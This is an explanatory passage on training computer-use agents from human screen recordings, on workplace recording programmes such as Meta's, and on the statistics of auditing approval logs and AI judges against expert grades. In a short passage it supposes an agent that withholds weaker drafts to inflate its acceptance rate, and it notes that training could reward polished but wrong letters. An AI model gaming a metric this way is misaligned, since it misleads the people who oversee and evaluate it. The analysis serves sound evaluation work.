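The software then matches each action with the screen the person saw before taking it. For a click, it goes back to when the mouse began to move, then searches backwards for the last frame that looks different. The frame from the moment of the click would reveal where to click, because the cursor is already on the right button.

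The recording doesn't show why the person took each action, so a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes the reasoning. It compares the screens before and after each action, flags actions that were wrong or unnecessary, and writes plausible reasoning for the others. Training skips the flagged actions, but the reasoning for later steps can mention the mistake and how the person corrected it.

This reconstructed reasoning makes a large difference. A model trained on about 27,000 recordings containing only screens and actions completed 4.4 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday desktop work. With the reasoning and other changes to the training, a seven-billion-parameter model completed 18.5 per cent after training on the same number of recordings. In a narrower comparison, a model trained with detailed reasoning that reflects on errors completed 15.3 per cent, against 11.5 per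 cent with a shorter kind of reasoning. But the reasoning is only a model's guess at why the person acted. If an adjuster phones a plumber because an earlier claim from the same address looked suspicious, the model might write that the insurer requires a call for every burst pipe, and training would teach the agent that rule.

The published dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks with an average of 18.6 steps, across more than 140 applications and 190 websites. The largest model that Wang and colleagues trained completed 45.0 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, compared with 5.0 per cent for the model they started from. Part of its training data came from another AI agent, so the improvement did not come from the human recordings alone.

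The team recruited 634 people, who each recorded about ten tasks an hour over six months of part-time work. At that rate, the published tasks took roughly 2,300 hours. The recordings cost about $20,000, or 90 cents each, and adding model-written reasoning brought the total to about $32,000. A GPT model rated most of the tasks as moderately or highly complex but classified only 12.9 per cent as requiring professional knowledge, so recordings of specialists would probably cost more.

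### The cleaning that remains

Two computer-use agents from August 2026 still learn from human recordings, but only as part of a larger training process. For *Qwen-CUA* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team and XLang Lab, people recorded long tasks on desktops that contained a user's own files, history and settings. Some tasks used professional software such as Blender, a 3D design program, where an agent is unlikely to discover expert methods by trial and error. A model again wrote the reasoning missing from the recordings, and the researchers filtered it for consistency with the screen and the recorded action.

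Qwen-CUA's reinforcement learning used about 40,000 constructed tasks, and its rewards came from programs that inspect the computer's state after the agent finishes, not from these recordings. The agent scored 86.2 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 73.3 for the earlier Qwen3.7. That gain came from recordings, demonstrations by other models and reinforcement learning combined, so it doesn't show how much the recordings contributed. The human effort recurs because, after each round of training, the team looks for weak areas and adds new recordings to the next round's data.

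*UI-Mate* (2026), by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, describes recording faults in more detail. Labels can be inconsistent, the cursor can reveal the next click, and a screenshot can show a window that is still loading. Software repairs the last two faults by choosing an earlier or a later frame. Programs also check that each action matches its recorded details, while a model checks that the person completed the task and that every action fits the visible change on the screen. Another model then adds reasoning in the format the agent uses, without changing the person's actions. A final check rejects reasoning that relies on information the agent wouldn't have had.

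Software does most of this work, so each recording can take little human time. However, these checks mainly establish that a recording is accurate. In the insurer's case, they could confirm that the adjuster sent a letter, but not that the letter named the right exclusion.

### Paid demonstrations and true by-products

In a paid demonstration, someone performs a task so that it can be recorded. This is deliberate labelling work, even though the person produces clicks instead of grades. The people who recorded AgentNet chose tasks from a list of popular applications or made up their own. The project encouraged complex tasks, asked for more than 15 steps and rejected recordings with fewer than five. Each recording came with a description of its goal, and a reviewer checked it. Qwen-CUA's recordings contain more realistic files and longer tasks, but they also come from annotators.

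A recording is a true by-product of work when the person would have done the same work anyway. Nobody states the goal, and the task may have no clear beginning or end. An insurance adjuster might open a burst-pipe claim, answer a colleague's question about another customer, go to lunch, and finish the claim letter in the afternoon. Before the recording could be used for training, a person or software would have to separate the claims, work out what the adjuster was trying to do in each, and find out how each one ended.

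The possible saving depends on what a demonstration costs. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded freelance workers doing longer professional tasks and paid them an average of $24.79 per task. A thousand recordings at that price would cost about $25,000, so recording the insurer's own adjusters could save roughly that much for one workflow, minus the cost of sorting the recordings and handling them lawfully.

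### From a recording to a reward

A recording shows one way one person did a task, but not how good the result was or what else would have worked. When the OpenCUA team turned 100 recorded tasks into a test, it added other valid actions to each step by hand. For example, a person can reopen a closed browser tab with a keyboard shortcut or through the history menu, and a grader that accepts only the recorded action would mark one of these wrong. Without such additions, a reward for matching the recording can be badly misleading. If ten steps in a claim each had two equally good options, an agent that chose between them at random would match the whole recording only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

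Imitation doesn't need a reward. The policy learns to make the recorded actions more likely, just as it can learn to reproduce an edited letter. It gives a careful check of the exclusions no more weight than an absent-minded click, unless somebody has filtered the click out. Imitation also trains the policy to copy mistaken payments. It is still a good way to start, because a policy that can't operate the claims system will never produce a letter to grade. Qwen-CUA and UI-Mate train this way first, then use reinforcement learning with programs that check the result.

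Another approach is to infer a reward from behaviour, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a reward under which the recorded behaviour would make sense. A common version assumes that a person chooses a course of action τ with probability

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / sum over τ′ of exp(R(τ′))

where R is the unknown reward and the sum covers all the available courses of action. Suppose adjusters phone the customer in 73 per cent of similar claims and write in the other 27 per cent. Phoning then gets a reward about one point higher, the same relationship as in the Bradley-Terry model for preferences.

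The calculation assumes that adjusters choose what they think is best for the claim, but they may phone because the letter software is slow. If every adjuster opens the contract first, the recordings can't show whether the order matters. Different rewards can also explain the same behaviour. On easy claims, an adjuster who cares about accuracy and one who only wants to close the file may act identically. To tell them apart, somebody would have to look at harder claims or ask the adjusters. OpenCUA uses imitation alone, and the rewards for Qwen-CUA and UI-Mate come from programs, so none of the three is evidence that this approach works for office recordings.

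The finished document may be more useful than the clicks. If an adjuster sent a letter and a supervisor accepted it, a model could write a rubric using the letter as a reference answer, and a judge could grade new drafts against that rubric. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, such rubrics matched those written by physicians, but clinicians had vetted the reference answers, while a busy supervisor may have accepted the letter without reading it. The result may therefore not extend to accepted office documents, and none of the projects in this section has tested whether it does.

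*UI-Mate* shows the risk of building a grader around one good result. Its team automatically produced checking programs that had to reject a task's starting state and accept one completed example. A language model then audited programs that had passed this test and flagged roughly 18 per cent as not matching their instructions. The most common fault, in 40 per cent of those cases, was matching the example too strictly.

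The team's remedy would also suit rubrics. The team turns a successful result into a plausible but wrong version, which the grader should reject, and a different valid version, which it should accept. For the burst-pipe letter, the wrong version could contain the correct sum but promise to replace the pipe, and the valid one could explain the same decision in a different order. A model could write both, but an adjuster should confirm that the valid one is acceptable.

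An insurer can try this without recording anyone's screen, because the letter, the contract and the decision are already in its claims system. A screen recording also shows the process, such as whether the adjuster looked at the photographs before refusing to pay for the pipe.

An optional part of UI-Mate's training offers one way to use that information. A teacher model extracts milestones from successful runs of a task and merges different valid routes into one structure. It then marks which milestones each new run completed, failed or could skip because it took another route. Training gives more weight to the steps that made progress in a successful run or caused the error in a failed one. Recordings of accepted claims might supply such milestones too. But UI-Mate's successful runs came from agents, and a program had already verified each result. For the insurer, an adjuster would have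 to decide which milestones a claim needs and which only reflect habit.

### What a recorded procedure adds

A recording can also help an agent without further training, if software turns it into written instructions. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* compares 48 human workers with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. The team's software reduced the average human recording from 5,831 actions to 981, then split each recording where the screen changed sharply. A language model joined related pieces and described the goal of each.

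In one task, an agent had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the bills properly and made up plausible numbers. When the team gave it the procedure from a human recording, the agent went through the bills one at a time, extracted the figures and completed the task correctly.

The same kind of help failed on a data-analysis task in which the agent couldn't get to the files it needed. Wang and colleagues think the agent already had the procedure but couldn't carry it out. When a person collected the files, the agent finished the analysis correctly, and 68.7 per cent faster than a person working alone. These are single examples, so they only suggest an explanation. A recorded procedure might help a claims agent that hasn't learned to compare the photographs with the plumber's report, but would do little for one that can't open the report.

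*UI-Mate* contains a larger test. It turns a demonstration into a list of subtasks, each with a goal, a description of the actions and a sign that it is finished. The agent reads the current subtask but still chooses its actions based on the live screen. On 33 long office tasks, one demonstration raised the rate of complete success from 17.2 to 35.4 per cent. In another set of 30 tasks, 18 improved and four got worse, perhaps because the agent misapplied the procedure or the procedure didn't fit the current screen.

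A stronger agent produced these demonstrations by performing exactly the same tasks, and people then completed unfinished parts and removed detours, so the demonstrations were not by-products of human work. An insurer would want to know whether a recording of last week's claim helps with a different claim this week. The UI-Mate team has 45 human recordings of related tasks that could test this, but has tried only ten so far, in a pilot.

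Recordings of ordinary work may also become less informative as more people use AI. About a quarter of the human workflows that Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded involved AI tools. Workers who relied on AI for a whole task spent more of their time reviewing and debugging, and their steps matched those of unaided workers 40.3 per cent of the time, while unaided workers' steps matched one another's 84.0 per cent of the time. If the insurer's adjusters already work from AI drafts, recordings of their screens will show a lot of checking and much less of how to settle a claim from the beginning.

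### Meta's recording programme

Meta has made the best-known attempt to collect training data that is a true by-product of work. In April 2026 it told its US employees that it would record how they use their work computers. Employees could then improve Meta's models "simply by doing their daily work", according to the internal memo quoted in TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, was to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* lists Google, LinkedIn and Wikipedia among the websites the programme covers.

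The memo's examples of tasks the models did poorly included choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, according to Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees' Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI* (2026). Recordings work well for teaching these skills because it is usually obvious whether someone picked the right menu item. They would be much less useful for judging a strategy document, especially since Meta said the tool wouldn't read files or attachments.

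Meta also said it wouldn't use the data to assess employees' performance and that it had safeguards for sensitive content, but it didn't specify what those safeguards would exclude. A tool that doesn't open attachments can still capture their contents by taking a screenshot while an employee is reading one.

Employees couldn't opt out at first. Meta was cutting about 10 per cent of its workforce around the same time, so many feared they were training their own replacements. More than 1,500 people signed a petition. By early June, Meta had told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, as Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, citing the BBC.

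Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company* (2026) reports that Meta paused the programme later that month because it had let the whole company see sensitive data. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) confirms that the paused programme was the Model Capability Initiative. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended after the protests and the leak, but it is unclear whether this was a new decision or the June pause.

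Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), an explainer on the programme, notes that accounts conflict on whether the recordings trained any model. The episode is therefore good evidence of how hard it is to collect such data, but no evidence of how much the data improves an agent.

### Consent, confidentiality and ownership

The OpenCUA project avoided much of this trouble by having people sign a consent form and letting them review everything the tool had recorded and choose what to upload. Project staff and GPT-4o then looked for private information, and the project rejected any task that contained it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the data leave out people who declined to take part once they understood the risks.

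The same rule would leave an insurer with almost no usable recordings. Nearly every screen in a claims department shows a name, an address or bank details, and some show medical records. An adjuster's consent doesn't cover the customer. The insurer could mask personal details, but it would have to check the masking, and some of the details affect the decision. It could have adjusters settle invented claims in a test system, but those recordings would again be paid demonstrations. If it let adjusters pause the recorder, as Meta did, they might do so for the most sensitive claims, which are often the ones a new agent handles worst.

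European employment law is another obstacle. US employers generally only have to tell staff about monitoring, as TechRadar notes, and some states require written notice. Artvoice reports that German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as when they suspect a serious crime, and that Italy bans electronic monitoring of productivity. It also cites the law professor Valerio De Stefano, who thinks the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would probably forbid such monitoring. How these rules apply to AI training is less certain, particularly if a company never uses the data to assess its staff. Asking for consent may not solve the problem, because employees who depend on the company for a salary can't easily refuse, and TechTarget notes that consent under the GDPR rarely counts as freely given in these cases.

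Collecting finished work raises the question of who owns it. WIRED reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had asked contractors to upload work from past jobs. The stated purpose was to evaluate AI models, so the report isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the files, but the ownership problem is the same whether the files are used for evaluation or training. A former employer or client may own a contractor's old spreadsheet, and the contractor may have promised to keep it confidential. Removing names doesn't give the contractor permission to share the spreadsheet, and the edited file may still contain a pricing formula that only the former employer would recognise as secret.

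An insurer can more easily use its own claim letters, since its employees wrote them for the company and it already stores them. It would still need a lawful reason to use customers' data for training, and permission to reuse any engineer's report or other outside document in the file. But a few hundred accepted letters are far easier to review and redact than months of screen video, and using them doesn't require the insurer to watch its adjusters work. Recording staff might save about $25,000 in paid demonstrations for a single workflow, but legal advice, redaction and secure storage could easily cost that much.

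## Checking cheap signals with a small expert audit, and what each route costs

Approvals, edits and accepted letters are much cheaper to collect than screen recordings, because the insurer's claims system can store them routinely. The insurer still has to check how far it can trust them. In an expert audit, qualified people carefully grade a random sample of outputs, and the insurer compares their grades with the cheap signal. Any comparison of by-product signals with rubrics should include the hours these experts spend.

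### How accurate entries make a misleading log

Careless approvals put false entries in a log, but a log can mislead even when every entry is accurate.

Adjusters can react only to the drafts they see. Suppose the claims agent, like Cursor's Tab model, has learned to offer a draft only when an adjuster is likely to accept it. It offers drafts for 600 out of 1,000 claims, and adjusters rightly accept 90 per cent of those drafts. If only 40 per cent of its drafts for the other 400 claims would have been good enough, its success rate over all claims is 70 per cent. The agent could raise its acceptance rate further by withholding more of its weaker drafts, even if its letters got no better.

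Some users also react more than others. Suppose the home and motor teams each receive 500 letters, and 90 per cent of the home team's letters and 60 per cent of the motor team's are right, so 75 per cent are right overall. If the home team comments on a tenth of its letters and the motor team on half, only 65 per cent of the 300 letters with comments are right.

Other evidence arrives late. A customer may not discover that a refusal letter gave the wrong reason until they appeal six months later, and until then the letter counts as a success. An insurer that retrains its agent every week would reward many such letters before the first appeal. Waiting for the appeals would give it better evidence, but by then it would probably have replaced the agent that wrote the letters.

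Logs can also leave out work. The workshop white paper *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may save time on the first draft but add effort in checking the output, handling exceptions and recovering from errors. If an adjuster spends 15 minutes checking a draft and then sends it unchanged, the log contains the same approval as if the check had taken one minute. The paper recommends recording total effort, including repairs.

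### What random sampling repairs

A random sample removes the first two distortions if the insurer draws it from the full list of claims instead of the log. The quiet home team's letters then have the same chance of an audit as the motor team's. Where the agent offered no draft, it can write one in the background for the auditor to grade. If the auditors read the letters, the audit also exposes approvals that adjusters gave without reading them.

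Sampling doesn't reveal late consequences any sooner, so the insurer could grade part of the sample again after six months, once most appeals have arrived. Sampling also doesn't correct a mistake that auditors share with adjusters, such as a department-wide misreading of an exclusion clause.

Wu and colleagues argue that oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer has competence, time, information and authority. They also warn that agents tend to take over the routine tasks from which junior staff learn to judge harder ones. An insurer could therefore draw random samples for years while its auditors became worse at grading them.

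Small samples also often miss rare errors. If the promised sum is wildly wrong in one letter in 500, a random audit of 200 letters has about a 67 per cent chance of missing every such error. A program that compares each letter with the claims system would be a better safeguard.

### Prediction-powered inference

The insurer could ignore the log and use only the audit, but the log covers many more letters. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use both. For average quality, the calculation is

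estimate = mean of the cheap signal over all outputs + mean of (expert grade − cheap signal) over the audited outputs

The first mean is precise but may be biased, and the second estimates and removes that bias, whatever its cause. Survey statisticians already knew this calculation as the difference estimator, and the team extended it to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

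Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has written 10,000 letters and adjusters accepted 90 per cent of them. Experts audit 200 letters, 180 of which adjusters had accepted, and give each a 1 if it was fit to send and a 0 if it wasn't. They find 28 letters that adjusters accepted but that were wrong, and four that adjusters rejected but that were right. The estimate is

0.90 + (4 − 28) / 200 = 0.78

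so about 78 per cent of the letters were good, and the log was 12 points too generous. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty from sampling, is

√( variance of the cheap signal / N + variance of the differences / n )

where N is 10,000 and n is 200. The variances are 0.09 and 0.1456, which gives 2.7 percentage points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 73 to 83 per cent. Using the 200 audits alone, the standard error would be 2.9 points. The log therefore saves few audits, since 200 audits with it do the work of about 233 without it.

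The log helps far more when it is accurate. If the experts audit 200 letters and find only six wrongly accepted and two wrongly rejected, the estimate is 88 per cent with a standard error of 1.4 points. That is about as precise as an estimate from 510 audits without the log.

The savings also varied widely when Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on scientific data. Using a computer-vision model, they needed 189 human-labelled images instead of 449 to establish that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. In a study of income and private health insurance, the method reduced the labels needed only from 6,653 to 5,569.

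### Why high agreement may save little

In the first example the log matched the experts on 84 per cent of letters, which sounds informative, but chance alone would produce about 72 per cent. The saving depends on correlation instead. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that, for pass-or-fail grades and uniform random sampling, no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of audits by more than

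1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the cheap signal and the expert grades. In the two examples ρ² is 0.22 and 0.64, so the limits are about 1.3 and 2.8, no matter how many letters the log covers.

To get close to these limits, the estimate has to give a poor signal less weight. A tuned version multiplies the signal by a weight λ in both places where it appears, and *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) describes a way to choose λ automatically. In the first example, the best λ is about 0.63, which lowers the standard error from 2.7 to 2.6 points. Tuning matters more as protection against uninformative signals, because without it a log unrelated to quality would make the estimate less precise than the audit alone.

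An LLM judge can also serve as the cheap signal. Dorner and colleagues found that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best double the effective number of audits. In their tests with pass-or-fail grades, the gain exceeded this limit only when the leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. Judges have improved since 2024, but so have the models they grade. The result assumes that judging a task is about as hard as doing it, so a judge could save more audits on easy checks, such as whether a letter names a clause.

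Uncorrected signals are particularly risky for comparing two versions of an agent. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with experts at rate r, its ranking is guaranteed to be correct only when the true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 32 percentage points at 84 per cent agreement. This is a worst case, but they also found that ten leading models were ranked badly out of order when the judge was Llama-3-70B, which was 79 per cent accurate on the same test.

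Auditing each version separately removes the bias but not the noise. Each version's estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of 3.8 points, which is too large for the insurer to reliably detect a three-point improvement.

### Where to spend the audits

On a fixed budget, more audits leave less money for collecting cheap grades. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate the share of outputs that experts should grade. If a cheap grade costs c_g, an expert grade costs c_h, MSE is the average squared difference between the two grades, and Var(H) is the variance of the expert grades, the best share is

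p = √( (c_g / c_h) × MSE / (Var(H) − MSE) )

When the MSE is about as large as Var(H), the cheap signal doesn't help this estimator, and the whole budget should go to expert grades. The first claims example is close to that point, with an MSE of 0.160 and a Var(H) of 0.172. If handling a log entry costs a thousandth as much as an audit, the formula gives an audit rate of about 12 per cent of letters in that example and 2.5 per cent in the more accurate one.

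The experts can also focus on letters where the log is likely to be wrong. The optimal probability of auditing a letter is proportional to the square root of the log's expected squared error, up to a threshold above which experts grade every letter. Suppose the log is wrong on 4 per cent of simple claims and 36 per cent of difficult ones. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.6, so the insurer should audit difficult claims at three times the rate of simple ones.

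To keep the estimate unbiased, the calculation divides each correction by the letter's chance of selection. If letters about simple claims have a 2 per cent chance and those about difficult claims have a 6 per cent chance, each audited letter counts for 50 letters in the first group and about 17 in the second. Every letter needs some chance of selection, including those that look safe. This method helps most when error rates vary a lot between claims, but nobody knows those rates at the start, and a poor guess reduces the benefit.

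### When the claims or the adjusters change

The basic method assumes that the audited letters come from the same mix of claims as the rest, and that nobody fitted the cheap signal to the audited letters. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also stresses the second condition. If the insurer uses its 200 audits to rewrite the judge's instructions, it needs fresh audits to measure how well the new judge works.

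A known change in the mix of claims is easy to correct by reweighting the audited letters. If storms accounted for 10 per cent of claims in the audited period and now account for 30 per cent, each audited storm letter should count three times as much. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that this works if letters with the same features are still as likely to be good as before. Reweighting can't correct for the agent handling storm claims worse than it used to.

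A change in people's behaviour is harder to detect. In the first example, adjusters accepted 97 per cent of the good letters and 64 per cent of the bad ones. If acceptance rose from 90 to 93 per cent while these two rates stayed the same, true quality would have risen from 78 to about 87 per cent. But acceptance would also rise if adjusters began to skim the letters. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such rates into its estimates for LLM judges. The insurer could do the same for adjusters, but it would need new audits to check whether the rates had changed.

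### An accurate average is not yet a reward

An audit can estimate average quality correctly and still contribute nothing to training. Subtracting 0.12 from every score in the log leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged. About 1,400 of the 9,000 accepted letters in the example are wrong, but the audit identifies only 28 of them, so training on the approvals would reward the other wrong letters.

To check a reward signal, experts should compare two drafts for the same claim and pick the better one, and the insurer should count how often the signal scores that draft higher. Reading 200 drafts gives 100 pairs, so if the signal and the experts agree on 80 per cent of them, the standard error is four percentage points. Ordinary approval logs can't supply these comparisons, because an adjuster usually sees only one draft per claim.

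Before training, Bansal and colleagues tested whether their judge distinguished strong query rewrites from weak ones, such as exact copies of the question, and whether it ranked the rewrites in the order the experts preferred.

The kind of error matters as well as the number, because a policy can learn to exploit a consistent mistake. If most of the 28 wrong letters were unusually polished, training on approvals would probably produce more letters that are polished but wrong. The insurer could use the audit to improve training indirectly by adding a criterion against that fault to its rubric.

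### Deciding which outputs go to an expert

An insurer may also want to send some letters without any review. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses expert grades to choose a rule for when to skip review. One model writes an answer, and a second model, the verifier, scores it and gives feedback for a revision. The rule releases the first answer that reaches a set score within a set number of rounds. Every other task goes to an expert.

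To choose the rule, the method runs the workflow on pilot tasks, with a randomly chosen score threshold for each. Experts grade the answers that pass. For each candidate rule, the method then calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit the organisation tolerates:

p-value = P( Binomial(R, α) ≤ B )

where R is the number of graded answers that the rule would have released, B is the number of errors among them and α is the tolerated error rate. The method approves a rule only if this probability is very small, with a stricter standard when there are many candidates. It then picks the approved rule that releases the most work. If it approves none, experts review everything.

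With a 5 per cent tolerance and 90 per cent confidence, approving a single candidate rule requires at least 45 graded answers without an error, because 0.95^45 is just under 0.10. Cho and Sun considered 30 candidates, which combined three thresholds with up to ten rounds. In that case, 88 graded answers without an error are enough to approve a rule that allows all ten rounds.

In tests on questions about financial reports, the method released only 2.5 per cent of new tasks on average when it had 1,000 graded answers, because 27 of 30 trials produced too little evidence to approve any rule. With 5,000 grades it released 24.2 per cent. About 1.2 per cent of the released answers were wrong. Rules that relied on the verifier alone did badly. Requiring five scores of at least 0.95 in a row released 76.9 per cent of tasks, but 5.7 per cent of those answers were wrong. Requiring three perfect scores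 in a row produced no errors but released only 1.3 per cent of tasks.

The guarantee requires more expert grades when the rule's error rate is close to the tolerance. In a simulation, Cho and Sun needed 600 grades when the error rate was five points below the tolerance, and 16,300 when it was one point below. At ten minutes per grade, the 5,000 grades in the financial test would take about 830 hours. If each released answer saved ten minutes of review, the organisation would recover those hours after about 20,700 further tasks. It would recover them sooner if experts had to check the pilot answers anyway.

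This test took its correct answers from a public benchmark and a corrected automatic grader, so it doesn't show how consistent working experts would be. The guarantee also applies only while the workflow and the kind of task stay the same. An insurer that kept training its agent would have to recalibrate the rule after each update. Wu and colleagues suggest delegating more when people can easily inspect the output and correct errors before they cause serious harm, which makes routine letters better suited to delegation than large payments.

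Releasing letters without review also changes the log, because adjusters then approve or edit only the letters that the rule held back. The insurer would have to keep auditing a random sample of the released letters to know whether they were still good enough.

### Hours for 50 workflows

The following illustrative comparison applies the earlier formula for human hours to an organisation with 50 workflows. It uses invented round numbers and leaves out later revisions.

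| Route | Assumed work | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| A rubric for every task | 500 tasks per workflow, 30 minutes each | 12,500 |
| One shared rubric per workflow | 100 graded examples per workflow, 10 minutes each | About 830 |
| Logging with an expert audit | 80 hours of common setup, 8 hours per workflow, 200 audits per workflow at 10 minutes each | About 2,150 |

Nearly 1,670 of the logging hours go to audits. If the organisation audits a outputs per workflow, logging takes as long as the shared rubrics when

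80 + (50 × 8) + (50 × a / 6) = 833

which gives an a of about 42. Below that number, logging takes fewer hours. But with 42 audits, the standard error would be 5.9 points in the first claims example, or 3.1 points if the log were as accurate as in the second. Such a small audit makes sense only for a log that is already known to be good.

Logging also takes fewer hours if careful checks are already part of somebody's job. It then needs no extra audits and takes 480 hours, compared with about 830 for the shared rubrics. However, supervisors' grades can't correct the average for all letters if they read only the letters that customers complain about. They can check large claims more often as long as every claim has a known chance of selection, because the weighting described earlier can correct for that.

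Shared rubrics take fewer hours than logging in the table only because it includes an audit for the log but none for the judge that applies the shared rubric. That judge can also be wrong. With the same 200 audits per workflow, the shared rubrics would take 2,500 hours, about 350 more than logging. Both routes would still take far less time than a rubric for every task.

The shared-rubric estimate may also be too low for complicated work. It allows about 17 hours per workflow, based on the Vanguard team's narrow search task, while *FinEvo-Bench* needed 60 hours for each of its financial scenes, including the tasks and reference answers. The logging estimate assumes that adjusters' reactions take no extra time. If adjusters spent ten seconds typing a reason for their reaction to each letter, and each workflow produced 10,000 letters, the reasons would take almost 1,400 hours across all the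 workflows.

The two routes also differ in how many drafts they can score for the hours spent. A judge with a shared rubric can score every draft that the policy samples in training, including several for the same claim. A log contains reactions only to the drafts that adjusters saw, so the organisation would have to train a reward model on those reactions before it could score other drafts. It might do better to train with the shared rubrics and use the logs to choose where to audit most heavily, for instance in a workflow where adjusters have suddenly begun to edit more.
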